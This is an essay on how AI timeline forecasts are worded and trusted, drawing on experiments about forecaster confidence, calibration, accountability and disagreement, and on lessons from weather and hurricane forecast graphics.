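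People seem to lose less trust when two forecasters disagree than when one forecaster changes a forecast. Burgeno describes an experiment by Su, Burgeno and Joslyn (2021) in which people saw snow forecasts from two forecasters a day before a possible storm. Trust fell substantially when the forecasts were inaccurate, but not when the forecasters merely disagreed. Participants' own estimates were close to a simple average of the two forecasts. They also chose to close schools more often when the forecasters disagreed, apparently because they took the disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

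Burgeno suggests that when two people disagree, listeners can blame the difficulty of the situation, but when one person gives two answers, they are more likely to blame that person. This could help explain why the public might tolerate a wide range of AI dates from different experts but hold it against Kokotajlo when he revises his.

Disagreement can still cause problems. Burgeno cites research in which people felt more confident in their own decisions when their financial advisers agreed, and in which conflicting weather warnings confused people. Before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, conflicting evacuation orders led some African American residents to think the storm was less serious and to stay. Conflicting instructions, however, are harder to deal with than two different estimates of snowfall.

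Averaging two snow forecasts makes sense because both are in inches of snow on the same day, but averaging AI dates makes sense only if they refer to the same milestone. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists several things that people may mean by a timeline, including the time until a company develops a certain AI system, until AI affects the physical world, and until humans can no longer change the outcome. A person could give a different date for each without contradicting themselves. Grace and colleagues' survey gives 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. The average of those dates, around 2081, would not be a forecast for either milestone.

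### How much do Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree?

If one news report gave Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder and another gave Lifland's date for AGI, readers would see a gap of about five years. That figure is based on the forecasters' medians from April 2026, the most recent update with enough detail for this comparison.

| Forecaster | Automated coder | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | About mid-2029 |
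| Lifland | Mid-2030 | About mid-2033 |

The AGI dates are approximate, because they come from subtracting a year and a half from the January medians.

Part of the five-year gap comes from comparing different milestones. If both reports had used the automated coder, the gap would have been two years. The other three years are the time between Lifland's own two dates. If both had used AGI, the gap would have been four years, and the difference between milestones would account for only one. The choice of milestone therefore explains one to three years of the gap, and real disagreement explains the rest. The split depends on which milestone is used for the comparison, because the two forecasters also disagree about how quickly AGI will follow the automated coder.

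Even specialists can misjudge how far they disagree. In an online discussion of the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one commenter claimed to hold a view between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. The commenter then checked the numbers for the two milestones, found their own forecasts were close to Lifland's on both, and admitted that their views weren't very stable.

By November, much of this disagreement had disappeared. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027, and everyone who wrote the update thought it would probably arrive that year. Mowshowitz put the chance of that at under 50%, "but not so far under". If they had given 55% and he had given 45%, their estimates would have differed by only ten percentage points, but a headline could still present this as a clash between people who think it will happen and someone who thinks it won't.

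Ramez Naam disagrees with the group much more deeply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that METR's measurements and the forecasts that rely on them greatly overestimate how long a task AI can complete in real research. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. He writes that the length of the tasks AI completed at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend had implied. Naam and the AI Futures Project disagree about what AI can already do, so agreeing on a definition of AGI wouldn't settle their dispute.

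## Does it help if a forecaster is named and keeps a public record?

Most people can't judge whether Naam or the AI Futures Project is right about what AI can do, but they could look at which forecaster has been right before. That works only if forecasters are accountable in some way, and people use "accountable" to mean several things. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) explains that psychologists who study accountability ask who must answer to whom, for what, under what rules and with what consequences.

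Accountability can mean being named, making claims that other people can check, having those claims scored, or losing something when they turn out wrong. A forecaster can have one of these without the others. For example, a columnist can sign every article without making a prediction definite enough to be wrong, and a Metaculus user can use a pseudonym while the site scores every forecast.

### Confidence in place of a record

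When people don't know an adviser's record, they often go by how confident the adviser is. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two invented financial advisers who gave the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought this adviser knew more, and in the third experiment they also thought this adviser had been right more often about whether a stock would rise.

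Suppose two advisers forecast whether each of ten stocks will rise. One gives every stock a 70% chance and the other gives every stock 95%. If seven rise, both advisers leaned the right way seven times, but the first has an average Brier score of 0.21 and the second has 0.27 (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than the second adviser. A client who takes the second adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge is rewarding the worse forecaster.

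Relying on a speaker's confidence is reasonable, because people who are sure of something are often more likely to be right. But it misleads when speakers face no penalty for overstating their confidence and listeners can't check their claims.

Listeners can change their minds about whom to believe once they see an error. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) presented people with two witnesses to a car accident. According to The Psychologist, a British magazine, people at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they did earlier that day, people found the unconfident witness more credible. In two later experiments, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. People preferred the witness who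 had been sure when right and unsure when wrong.

### Would people check a record if they could?

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens when finding out about errors takes some effort. Participants, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders and could win a prize for accuracy. An invented adviser, who had supposedly seen full-length pictures, named a ten-pound range and gave a probability that it was right. This probability averaged 95% for confident advisers and 30% for unconfident ones. Some advisers were right about five photographs in a row, and others were wrong about all five.

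In the first experiment, all 184 participants learned the right answers. Among advisers who were always wrong, they rated the confident one 2.2 and the unconfident one 2.8 on a five-point credibility scale. Among advisers who were always right, the confident one scored slightly higher, at 4.0 against 3.7.

In the second experiment, 377 people received different amounts of information about the adviser's accuracy. The table shows how far they moved their guesses towards the adviser's, where 100% means they adopted the adviser's answer.

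| What participants could find out about accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Told after every photograph | 72% | 63% |
| Could pay to be told | 77% | 54% |
| Nothing | 93% | 60% |

The difference in the top row could be due to chance. In the other two rows, confident advisers clearly had more influence, and whether they were right made no significant difference.

Only 44% of those who could pay for information ever did so. Fewer people paid at least once to check a confident adviser (35%) than an unconfident one (53%). Confidence therefore made people easier to persuade and less likely to discover that they had been wrongly persuaded.

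However, participants had to give up one lottery ticket for the information, which was a lot when they could earn at most two per photograph, and it came too late to help with the current guess. Many may have sensibly decided it wasn't worth it. Looking up an AI forecaster's record takes only time, but a news reader has no prize to gain from doing it.

The errors were also much clearer than any AI forecaster's. If an adviser who claimed 95% confidence were well calibrated, five misses in a row would have about a one in three million chance. A forecaster who misses one date for one milestone gives readers far less reason to change their minds.

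### Sounding sure and being certain

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found that forecasters mostly don't have to choose between being honest about uncertainty and being believed. Across 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people judged confident advisers more favourably than advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not dislike advice that gave a range, a numerical probability, or the judgement that one event was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain.

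These results suggest that people would trust "I've studied this closely, and I put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30%" more than "I'm not sure, but maybe 30%", although the forecast is the same. Wording still matters in small ways. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception, that people disliked hearing an adviser who seemed confident add "probably".

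Giving a range can make a forecast more persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) showed people an adviser's numerical estimate either alone or with a confidence interval, a range the adviser thinks is likely to contain the answer. In all but one of the studies, people who saw the interval were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

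These findings are hard to reconcile with Price and Stone's, because their overconfident adviser also gave probabilities and still did better than the calibrated one. One possible explanation is that people like a forecaster who seems to know something, and a number near 100% suggests knowledge when the answer seems knowable. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation left little doubt. The arrival date of AGI is very uncertain, so a forecaster who sounds certain of it may impress some readers and put off others.

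### Does keeping score make forecasts better?

The best-known evidence on public forecasters comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. According to WNYC Studios' *The guessing game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about 20 years, and by 2003 had analysed more than 82,000 of their predictions. According to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the experts answered each question by dividing ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election. Tetlock then scored their calibration and how well they distinguished what would happen from what wouldn't.

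*How accurate are your pet pundits* (Tetlock, 2010) reports that the results favoured sceptics, who doubted that newspapers and television drop pundits who are often wrong and suspected that more famous pundits might even be less accurate. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand "were more overconfident than their colleagues". Fame may encourage people to exaggerate, or editors may prefer people who already do. Either way, readers can infer little about a pundit's accuracy from fame. Nobody had scored the pundits' forecasts before Tetlock, so they were named but had no record to live up to.

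In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested whether scoring itself improves forecasts. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their results, for how they reached their forecasts, for both, or for neither. Earlier research had suggested that people judge worse when they have to answer for results, but Chang and colleagues found long-term benefits, at least for uncertain and changing events. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of pundits who differ in many other ways. But tournament forecasters don't have to please voters or investors, and can concentrate on the score.

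Tetlock said in an interview with Beck (2017) that accountability almost always changes people's decisions, but not always for the better. It sometimes leads them to say what their audience already thinks. An AI forecaster whose readers and colleagues all expect AGI soon has a social reason to expect it too.

Scoring can also help audiences find good forecasters, which is how the tournaments identified superforecasters. But a good record on one subject may not carry over to another. The superforecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics had earned their reputation mostly on politics and economics.

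### When blame makes forecasts worse

Forecasters can most easily avoid blame by predicting nothing definite. Eli Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, whereas every strange event in a detailed scenario gives critics something to attack. Kokotajlo similarly said in *forecasts vs. fiction*, an interview with Jasmine Sun (2025), that people avoid writing scenarios partly because nobody can criticise them later for thoughts they never wrote down.

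Staying silent can help a forecaster's reputation even when the audience reasons well. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which an analyst who cares about reputation chooses when to make a prediction. Any prediction damages the analyst's reputation in the short run, and later predictions damage it more, while staying silent slowly improves it. The analyst in the model is idealised, but the result matches what Kokotajlo describes.

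Forecasters who have to give a forecast may lean towards the error that people will forgive. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that when the Weather Channel, an American television network, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Viewers are angry when they get wet without a warning, but they enjoy an unexpectedly dry day. Local television forecasts were worse. When stations in Kansas City gave a 100% chance of rain, it stayed dry about a third of the time. The National Weather Service's forecasts were better calibrated, though most viewers couldn't name anyone who worked there. They could name the presenter on their local station, and being known gave presenters a reason to please the public.

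Judging the presenters by their Brier scores would discourage this, but television stations compete for viewers, and few viewers keep score.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, write that politicians ask intelligence agencies to predict things that may be unpredictable, then blame them for both missed threats and false alarms. They call this "accountability ping-pong" and propose measures of accuracy that both political parties agree on and can inspect. An agency could then defend a forecast that looked bad in hindsight by showing its whole record.

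The trial that followed the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, is an example of severe punishment. Early that year, a long series of small tremors worried people in the city, and members of an official risk commission met there on 31 March. Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television reporter that the tremors were favourable because they released energy, and agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. In 2014 an appeal court cleared the scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld that decision in 2015.

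Prosecutors accused the scientists of assessing the risk carelessly and reassuring the public, though people often say the court convicted them for failing to predict an earthquake. Relatives said the reassurance had persuaded victims to stay indoors that night. It is reasonable to hold an official responsible for telling people they are safe when nobody knows that. But a scientist who has seen colleagues sentenced to prison may decide to say nothing in public, or to warn about every tremor, and neither would help residents.

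An adviser is easier to judge fairly if they give a probability along with their advice. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2018), Bolton and Katok had students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss. Firm recommendations worked better when the best choice was the one players would have made without a forecast. Probabilities worked better when players needed to choose differently, because false alarms weakened the influence of firm advice to change course more than that of probabilities. Giving players both kept most of the benefits of each.

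Sometimes a named forecaster admits a mistake. In January 2015, the US National Weather Service forecast about two feet of snow for New York City, and the city closed its subway. The storm passed further east than expected and buried parts of Long Island and New England, but Central Park got just under ten inches. Gary Szatkowski, who ran the office for Philadelphia and much of New Jersey, apologised on Twitter to officials and the public. The service's director, Louis Uccellini, said it should have communicated the uncertainty better.

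When a forecast comes from a named person rather than an average of many forecasts, that person can apologise for a miss, and people may respect the honesty. But forecasters who apologise for every apparent miss also encourage people to think that every apparent miss is a mistake.

### A good record can mislead

A forecaster can have a well-calibrated record and still forecast poorly or dishonestly. Suppose she has given ten events a 70% chance and only four have happened. She then picks ten events that are practically certain and gives each of them a 70% chance too. All ten happen, so 14 of the 20 events, or 70%, have happened, and her record is perfectly calibrated.

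A forecaster can also use calibrated forecasts to push people towards a decision. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In an invented example, an adviser knows which three of ten start-ups will succeed, and investors will back any start-up with at least a 50% chance. She gives 50% to the three good ones and to three bad ones, and 0% to the rest. Her forecasts are calibrated, because half of the start-ups she gave 50% succeed and none of those she gave 0% do, but investors have backed six companies instead of three.

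The Brier score penalises both tricks, because the forecaster would have scored better by stating what she knew. But the penalty matters to her only if her audience cares about the score. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) found, in another mathematical model, that customers respond less to a platform's forecasts when the platform loses little by being miscalibrated. By the same reasoning, people should give less weight to a forecast about AI from someone who would lose nothing by being wrong.

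### What did Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast show?

The most admired record in AI forecasting is Daniel Kokotajlo's blog post *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the next five years that he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He told Sun that writing it took about two months of half-time work. It described a world full of chatbots and discussed what they would say about their own feelings and how companies might train them to give dull, approved answers. Sun says the post's accuracy is part of why people took *AI 2027* seriously.

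Astral Codex Ten says of the forecaster, "He got it all right", then lists exceptions. Two events happened in late 2022, earlier than he had predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China, which he had expected in mid-2024, and AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy, which he had expected in 2025. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he expected did not happen.

This is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than the number of correct details suggests. Many of the details depended on one idea, that language models would keep improving quickly, so they were likely to be right or wrong together. The post contained few probabilities, so his calibration is hard to assess. People also remember the post because it did well. If a hundred people had published such scenarios, the best one would look remarkable even if everyone had been guessing.

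Kokotajlo's own account partly answers the objection that his post was simply the luckiest of many scenarios. He thinks dozens of people could have written something as accurate, but they were busy building AI or trying to make it safe. If few people published scenarios, luck is a less likely explanation for his accuracy. The post is good evidence that he understood where chatbots were heading, but it is weaker evidence for any particular AGI date, and he has changed his own estimate several times since.

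### Marking one's own work

Lifland and Kokotajlo could not calculate Brier scores for the predictions for 2025 in *AI 2027*, because most events in the scenario had no probabilities. They instead estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

Some predictions were clearly wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, AI's score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as the scenario predicted. The revenue prediction was more accurate, as OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

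The overall score depended on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. Averaging all 15 numerical predictions gave 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power. They didn't want one subject to count for so much, so they averaged by category instead, even though this lowered the score to between 58% and 66%.

Other choices were less clear-cut. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete had grown at 1.04 times the speed of a typical *AI 2027* forecast, but at only 0.66 times the speed shown in the group's published graph, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both numbers. Their score for how much AI speeds up AI research rested on their own estimates. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project conceded that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high because it was made before an important study came out. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, the group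 explained that one low score of 17% came mostly from this revision to the starting point, not from slower growth.

They also judged most of the scenario's descriptions in words to be on pace. Marking their own work is a more serious problem here, because a description like "agents struggle to get widespread usage" leaves a lot of room for judgement. They admitted that one prediction had already been true when they published it, and reported that the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, not three to nine months. A reader replied that they hadn't named the company.

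The group published its numerical misses and concluded that progress had been slower than in the scenario. Critics had expected it to be more evasive. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, the researcher Saffron Huang complained that it was hard to tell which details the authors stood behind, and her interviewer predicted that if an event didn't happen on time, they would say the general trend still held. This was unfair about the numbers, but an independent judge would have been more convincing than the group in assessing the scenario's verbal descriptions.

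Short-term results may also be weak evidence about AGI. One survey asked forecasters to predict AI benchmark scores for the end of 2025. They expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the result was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that those who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast faster progress on benchmarks. Slow benchmark progress would therefore count against many people who expect AGI early. But someone may expect AGI late because they think benchmarks measure the wrong things, and they and someone who expects AGI in 2028 could both forecast every score correctly.

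### Putting money on it

A bet names both people, fixes the terms and makes one of them pay. At the end of 2024, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to charity, and if it can, Marcus will give $2,000. These terms are fair only if AI has about a 91% chance of succeeding. If both men care only about the money, Brundage must think the chance is higher than that and Marcus must think it is lower. But the bet doesn't show how much lower Marcus's estimate is, which could be 5% or 85%.

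Bets about catastrophe are even harder to interpret, because nobody could collect their winnings if the world ended. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan therefore paid Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, $100 in advance. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. This is equivalent to borrowing for 13 years at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so someone with no fear of AI could accept Yudkowsky's side of the bet as an ordinary loan.

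An offer to bet may also be mostly a way of sounding confident. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a promise by Victor Taelin to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems as well as he could. The list marks his prediction as false. It does the same for someone's forecast of a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Apparently none did, but that doesn't make a 60% forecast false in the way it would a definite prediction.

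Forecasters can stake their reputations without betting money. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a critic of *AI 2027* says he imagined gloating at Christmas 2027, then realised it wouldn't count unless he published his predictions first. One of those predictions is that "nothing particularly scary happens", so he may still have to argue about what counts as scary.

### Company heads and anonymous crowds

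The forecasters whom the public hears most are not the most accountable in every respect.

| Forecaster | Named? | Claims others can check? | Who scores them? | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | Yes | Sometimes | Outsiders, if anyone | Some reputation |
| Writers of *AI 2027* | Yes | Many, but mostly without probabilities | Mainly themselves | Reputation |
| Metaculus user | Often only by username | Yes | The site | Points and rank |
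| Researcher in Grace and colleagues' survey | No | Yes, eventually | Nobody | Nothing |

Company heads have a commercial interest in their forecasts. Sah and colleagues note that many professional advisers earn money when people follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate. Similarly, an early date for AGI can attract investors and staff now, while any embarrassment comes years later and may not be great. After Elon Musk missed his dates for self-driving cars, newspapers still reported his forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates that forecast "mostly false".

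Forecasters with a stake in their forecasts can still be right, though. Company heads see unreleased systems, and readers who had ignored their forecasts because of that stake would have been less accurate over the 18 months that Todd examined. It would be better to ask company heads for a probability and a milestone that somebody else can check.

Metaculus forecasts aren't made to sell anything, and the site fixes the criteria in advance and keeps the scores. But no particular person can explain why a forecast changed or answer for a mistake. We don't know whether the public would trust these forecasts more than a company head's. Neither Menon and Zhang nor Aoki and colleagues named the sources of the forecasts they showed people, so their experiments can't show what effect naming a source has.

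None of the experiments described here shows that the public knows about AI forecasters' records or uses them. There are a few anecdotes, but they involve people who follow AI closely. Sun, a journalist, cited Kokotajlo's 2021 post as a reason for his credibility, and Huang's interviewer remembered someone who insisted that *AI 2027* deserved attention because its authors were "superforecasters". The participants who could buy information about their adviser's accuracy did so only 22% of the time, even though the record was one click away and they had a prize to win. A newspaper reader would first have to know that a record exists. If a journalist put one sentence about the record beside the forecast, the reader wouldn't have to look for it.

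## Which methods from weather forecasting could work for AI timelines?

People who report AI forecasts have to choose how to word them, a problem weather services have worked on for decades. *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (Ripberger et al., 2022) reviewed studies of risk messages that included probabilities. It concluded that ordinary people can understand and use probabilities if forecasters present them well, and that probabilities then generally improve people's decisions. But AI timelines differ from weather forecasts in several ways that affect how much of this research carries over.

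| | Weather forecast | AI timeline |
|---|---|---|
| How often forecasters issue it | Every few hours or every day | Continuously on Metaculus, a few times a year or less elsewhere |
| When people learn the outcome | Within hours or days | After years or decades |
| How clearly forecasters define the event | Clearly, such as measurable rain at a given place | Differently from one forecast to the next |
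| Comparable past cases | Many earlier days and storms | None for the first AGI |
| Whether the forecast can change the outcome | No | Yes, through investment or new laws |
| What the reader has to decide | Whether to take an umbrella or leave home | What to study, how to save, how to vote |

### What the differences mean

People who played the road-salting game could compare forecasts with results for up to 120 nights. Real weather gives people similar practice. The US National Hurricane Center, for example, issues a new track forecast every six hours, according to the disaster-risk website PreventionWeb. Metaculus updates its AGI forecast even more often, but every update is about the same event, so readers will see at most one result. We can therefore learn little about trust in AI timelines from findings on how trust grows or falls over many forecasts. Experiments in which people interpret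 a single forecast without learning the outcome are a better guide.

Meteorologists sometimes disagree on how to define a chance of rain, but Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that weather forecasters check it in much the same way, by counting the days when it rained. AI forecasters have no shared test. Explaining the percentage more clearly won't help a reader who has a different milestone in mind from the forecaster's.

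The lack of past cases weakens two other methods. A weather service can calculate how wide a range should be from its earlier errors, and it can say that rain falls on three out of ten days like tomorrow. An AI forecaster has to choose the width by judgement and has no earlier AGIs to count.

A forecast of early AGI could attract investors and speed AI up, or persuade governments to slow it down. Climate scientists have a similar problem, since their warnings may lead governments to cut emissions. They make separate projections for low, intermediate and high emissions, and AI forecasters could likewise make one projection with a deliberate slowdown and one without. But readers may notice only one of the projections. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with three experts who work with climate models or in related fields, one of whom had noticed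 that many people look at just one scenario because they are short of time.

The evidence that probabilities improve decisions is the hardest to apply to AI. In the salting game, anyone could work out how likely freezing had to be before salt was worth buying, but a student can't work out how likely AGI would have to be before a law degree stopped being worthwhile.

Long-range climate projections resemble AI timelines more closely than weather forecasts do in most of these respects. They describe conditions in 2050 or 2100 that have no close precedent and depend on what people do in the meantime. But their outcomes are easier to check than the arrival of AGI, because scientists can measure temperature.

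### Understanding, trust and decisions

The way a forecast is presented can do well on one measure and poorly on another. *Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) tested 218 people on a version of the salting game in which some read the forecast and others heard it in a synthetic voice. Hearing the forecast led to riskier decisions, while reading it made people less confident in their choices. The voice did not increase trust.

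People's preferences are not a reliable guide either. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (Craig, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people did not always understand their preferred format better, and some became overconfident about how well they understood it. A newspaper that asks readers which AI chart they like best could therefore choose one that misleads them.

### Naming the event and the deadline

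People get confused when forecasters don't name the event and say what the percentage counts, and this confusion is the main evidence for doing both. Gigerenzer and colleagues measured the confusion but didn't test whether a better definition would remove it. They concluded that the explanations on Italian websites had only a limited effect on the people they interviewed in Milan, but this is weak evidence against explanations because many of those people had probably never seen the websites.

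AI forecasts need to define the milestone they predict, because the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey gave very different dates for similar milestones. A definition may not remove all the confusion, however.

The deadline can also mislead people. Craig and colleagues, who combined the findings of 17 earlier reviews, report that Ripberger's group found people commonly make the mistake of thinking the risk is greatest at the end of the forecast period. In the invented programmer forecast, AI has a 52% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. The least likely of the four years is 2030, with a 9% chance compared with 18% for 2027, but someone who hears the forecast might think it is the most likely. Saying "at some point before the end of 2030" might prevent the mistake, though it may not be enough on its own.

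### Numbers and words together

Craig and colleagues conclude that numbers communicate risk better than words, and that combining the two may be best. Of the 17 reviews they drew on, 12 were about health risks. Only one of the 17 estimated the size of the effects on understanding.

Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are a closer parallel to AI timelines. Readers' interpretations of words such as "likely" were closer to the intended probability when a numerical range appeared beside the word.

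The order of words and numbers may matter too. In *Understanding "Unlikely (20% Likelihood)" or "20% Likelihood (Unlikely)" Outcomes* (2018), Jenkins, Harris and Lark asked people which outcomes fitted various phrases. When "unlikely" stood alone or came before the number, people often chose outcomes so extreme that they had never occurred. The volcano experiment measured trust rather than understanding, and "unlikely (20% likelihood)" reduced trust more after an eruption than the number alone did. Both results suggest putting the number first.

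An AI forecaster could also leave out words like "unlikely." Saying "a 30% chance, so it's unlikely" tells readers which outcome to expect, but the forecaster may lose more credibility if the predicted AI advance does happen. Stating the 70% chance that it won't happen gives readers the same help without the word.

### The chance that it won't happen

Students in Joslyn's third experiment made fewer mistakes about rain when they also saw the chance of no rain. The experiment measured their understanding, so it doesn't show whether they would have trusted the forecast more or made better decisions.

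Stating both the chance that an event will happen and the chance that it won't suits AI forecasts because "a 30% chance by 2030" leaves out the more likely outcome. Adding "and a 95% chance that it won't happen" to "a 5% chance of extinction" would also make the warning harder to mistake for a prediction of doom. However, some readers might find the second number too reassuring and ignore a 5% chance that they ought to worry about.

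A forecast of rain for tomorrow has two possible outcomes, rain or no rain, but "no AGI by 2030" covers both AGI in 2031 and no AGI at all. Readers can plan better if the forecaster separates the near future from the distant one, for example by dividing the future into a few periods, ending with "later or never", and giving each a probability so that the total is 100%. If the forecaster instead gives 30% by 2030 and 55% by 2040, some readers may add the two numbers, although the 55% already includes the 30%.

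### Ranges

*Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 89 studies. It found that people understood ranges better when the forecast gave both the lower and the upper number, and understood more when the forecast explained why the information was uncertain. Only seven studies used nationally representative samples, and many used students or people recruited online. The review also left out forecasts that expressed uncertainty only as a single probability, so it can't show whether a range works better than "a 30% chance by 2030".

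A range also needs a stated probability. One expert whom Zou and colleagues interviewed said that people who see a figure with some uncertainty around it often can't tell whether they are looking at every result or a statistical summary. Readers of "AGI between 2028 and 2045" have the same problem unless the forecaster says how likely AGI is to arrive in that period.

Climate projections usually give a range of temperatures for a fixed year, whereas AI timelines usually give a range of years for a fixed event, such as the arrival of AGI. This creates a problem that climate projections don't have, because AGI may never arrive. If a forecaster thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it never will, there is no year by which it is 90% likely to have arrived, so a range from the 10% year to the 90% year has no upper end. Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving the chance that AGI arrives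 within a fixed period, such as the next ten years.

### Counting cases

Some researchers prefer counts, such as "3 of 10 days", to percentages. Psychologists often call these counts natural frequencies. *Striking a Balance* (2024), a paper about forecast charts, mentions research that favours phrases like "5 out of 10" because they are closer to everyday experience than "50%". But Joslyn and Nichols found in *Probability or Frequency?* (2009) that people understood a weather forecast better when it used a percentage rather than a count.

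The argument for expressing probabilities as counts is weaker for AI, because the forecaster has to imagine the cases. Still, "in 30 of 100 possible futures" makes clear what the 30 refers to, as the young Athenian's "100 lives" did, so readers should be less likely to mistake it for 30% of experts or 30% of jobs. But they might think someone had run 100 simulations.

A picture can show the same counts. Craig and colleagues found that bar charts and icon arrays (grids of small symbols, some of them coloured) improved people's understanding of risks. One review they used covered 13 randomised trials of computer-supported visual aids for cancer risks. It found promising results for icon arrays, bar charts and pie charts compared with text, though some trials found little or no effect. For an AI timeline, a grid of 100 futures could use one colour for each period and leave "later or never" grey.

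### The hurricane cone

The best-known forecast graphic is the National Hurricane Center's "cone of uncertainty", which dates from 2002. It starts at the storm and widens along the forecast path of the storm's centre. The National Hurricane Center (2026) draws it by placing circles along the path and enclosing the area they sweep out. Each circle contains two thirds of the forecast errors from the past five years. In 2026, the circles for Atlantic storms have a radius of 39 nautical miles (72 km) one day ahead and 200 nautical miles (370 km) five days ahead.

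The cone on a hurricane forecast map widens because the forecast becomes less certain further ahead. It doesn't show how large the storm will be. The cone is drawn around a series of circles, one for each forecast time, and the storm's centre should fall outside any given circle about a third of the time.

Many people misread the cone of uncertainty on hurricane forecast maps. In a survey of more than 2,800 Florida residents, described in the University of Miami's *Cone of uncertainty graphic to feature more information* (2024), some thought they would be safer just outside the cone, and others thought there was no risk beyond its edge. Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* reports that people also often mistake a wider cone for a bigger storm.

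These mistakes are understandable, because the cone shows where the centre of the storm may go, while residents want to know whether their own house is in danger. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Cone Graphic Change Announcement* acknowledges that people take the cone for a map of their risk from strong winds. The new version that became standard in 2026 adds colours for inland areas under a watch (dangerous conditions are possible) or a warning (forecasters expect them).

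Researchers at Florida State University tested the new version on people in Florida and Georgia. It helped them find the areas under a watch but not those under a warning. It didn't change how much risk they perceived or whether they intended to protect themselves.

The National Hurricane Center is also trying out a cone that should contain the storm's centre 90% of the time instead of two thirds (National Weather Service, 2026). That should mean fewer surprises, but the cone normally has to be wider, and some people will mistake the extra width for a bigger storm.

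A chart that shows AI forecasts as a shaded band of dates could cause similar mistakes. If the band runs from 2028 to 2045, readers may think that AGI can't arrive in 2027 or 2050. Most readers also want to know when AI will affect their own job, and the band, like the cone, may not answer their question. It shows when AI might become able to do certain work.

In *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026), data journalists describe maps that use colour to show the chance of hurricane-force winds in each area. A map like this answers the resident's question more directly. The equivalent for AI would be the chance that AI can do the work of a nurse or an accountant by a given year, with a separate forecast of when employers will use it. One journalist also suggested drawing 1,000 simulated storm paths instead of a cone.

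### Several forecasts on one chart

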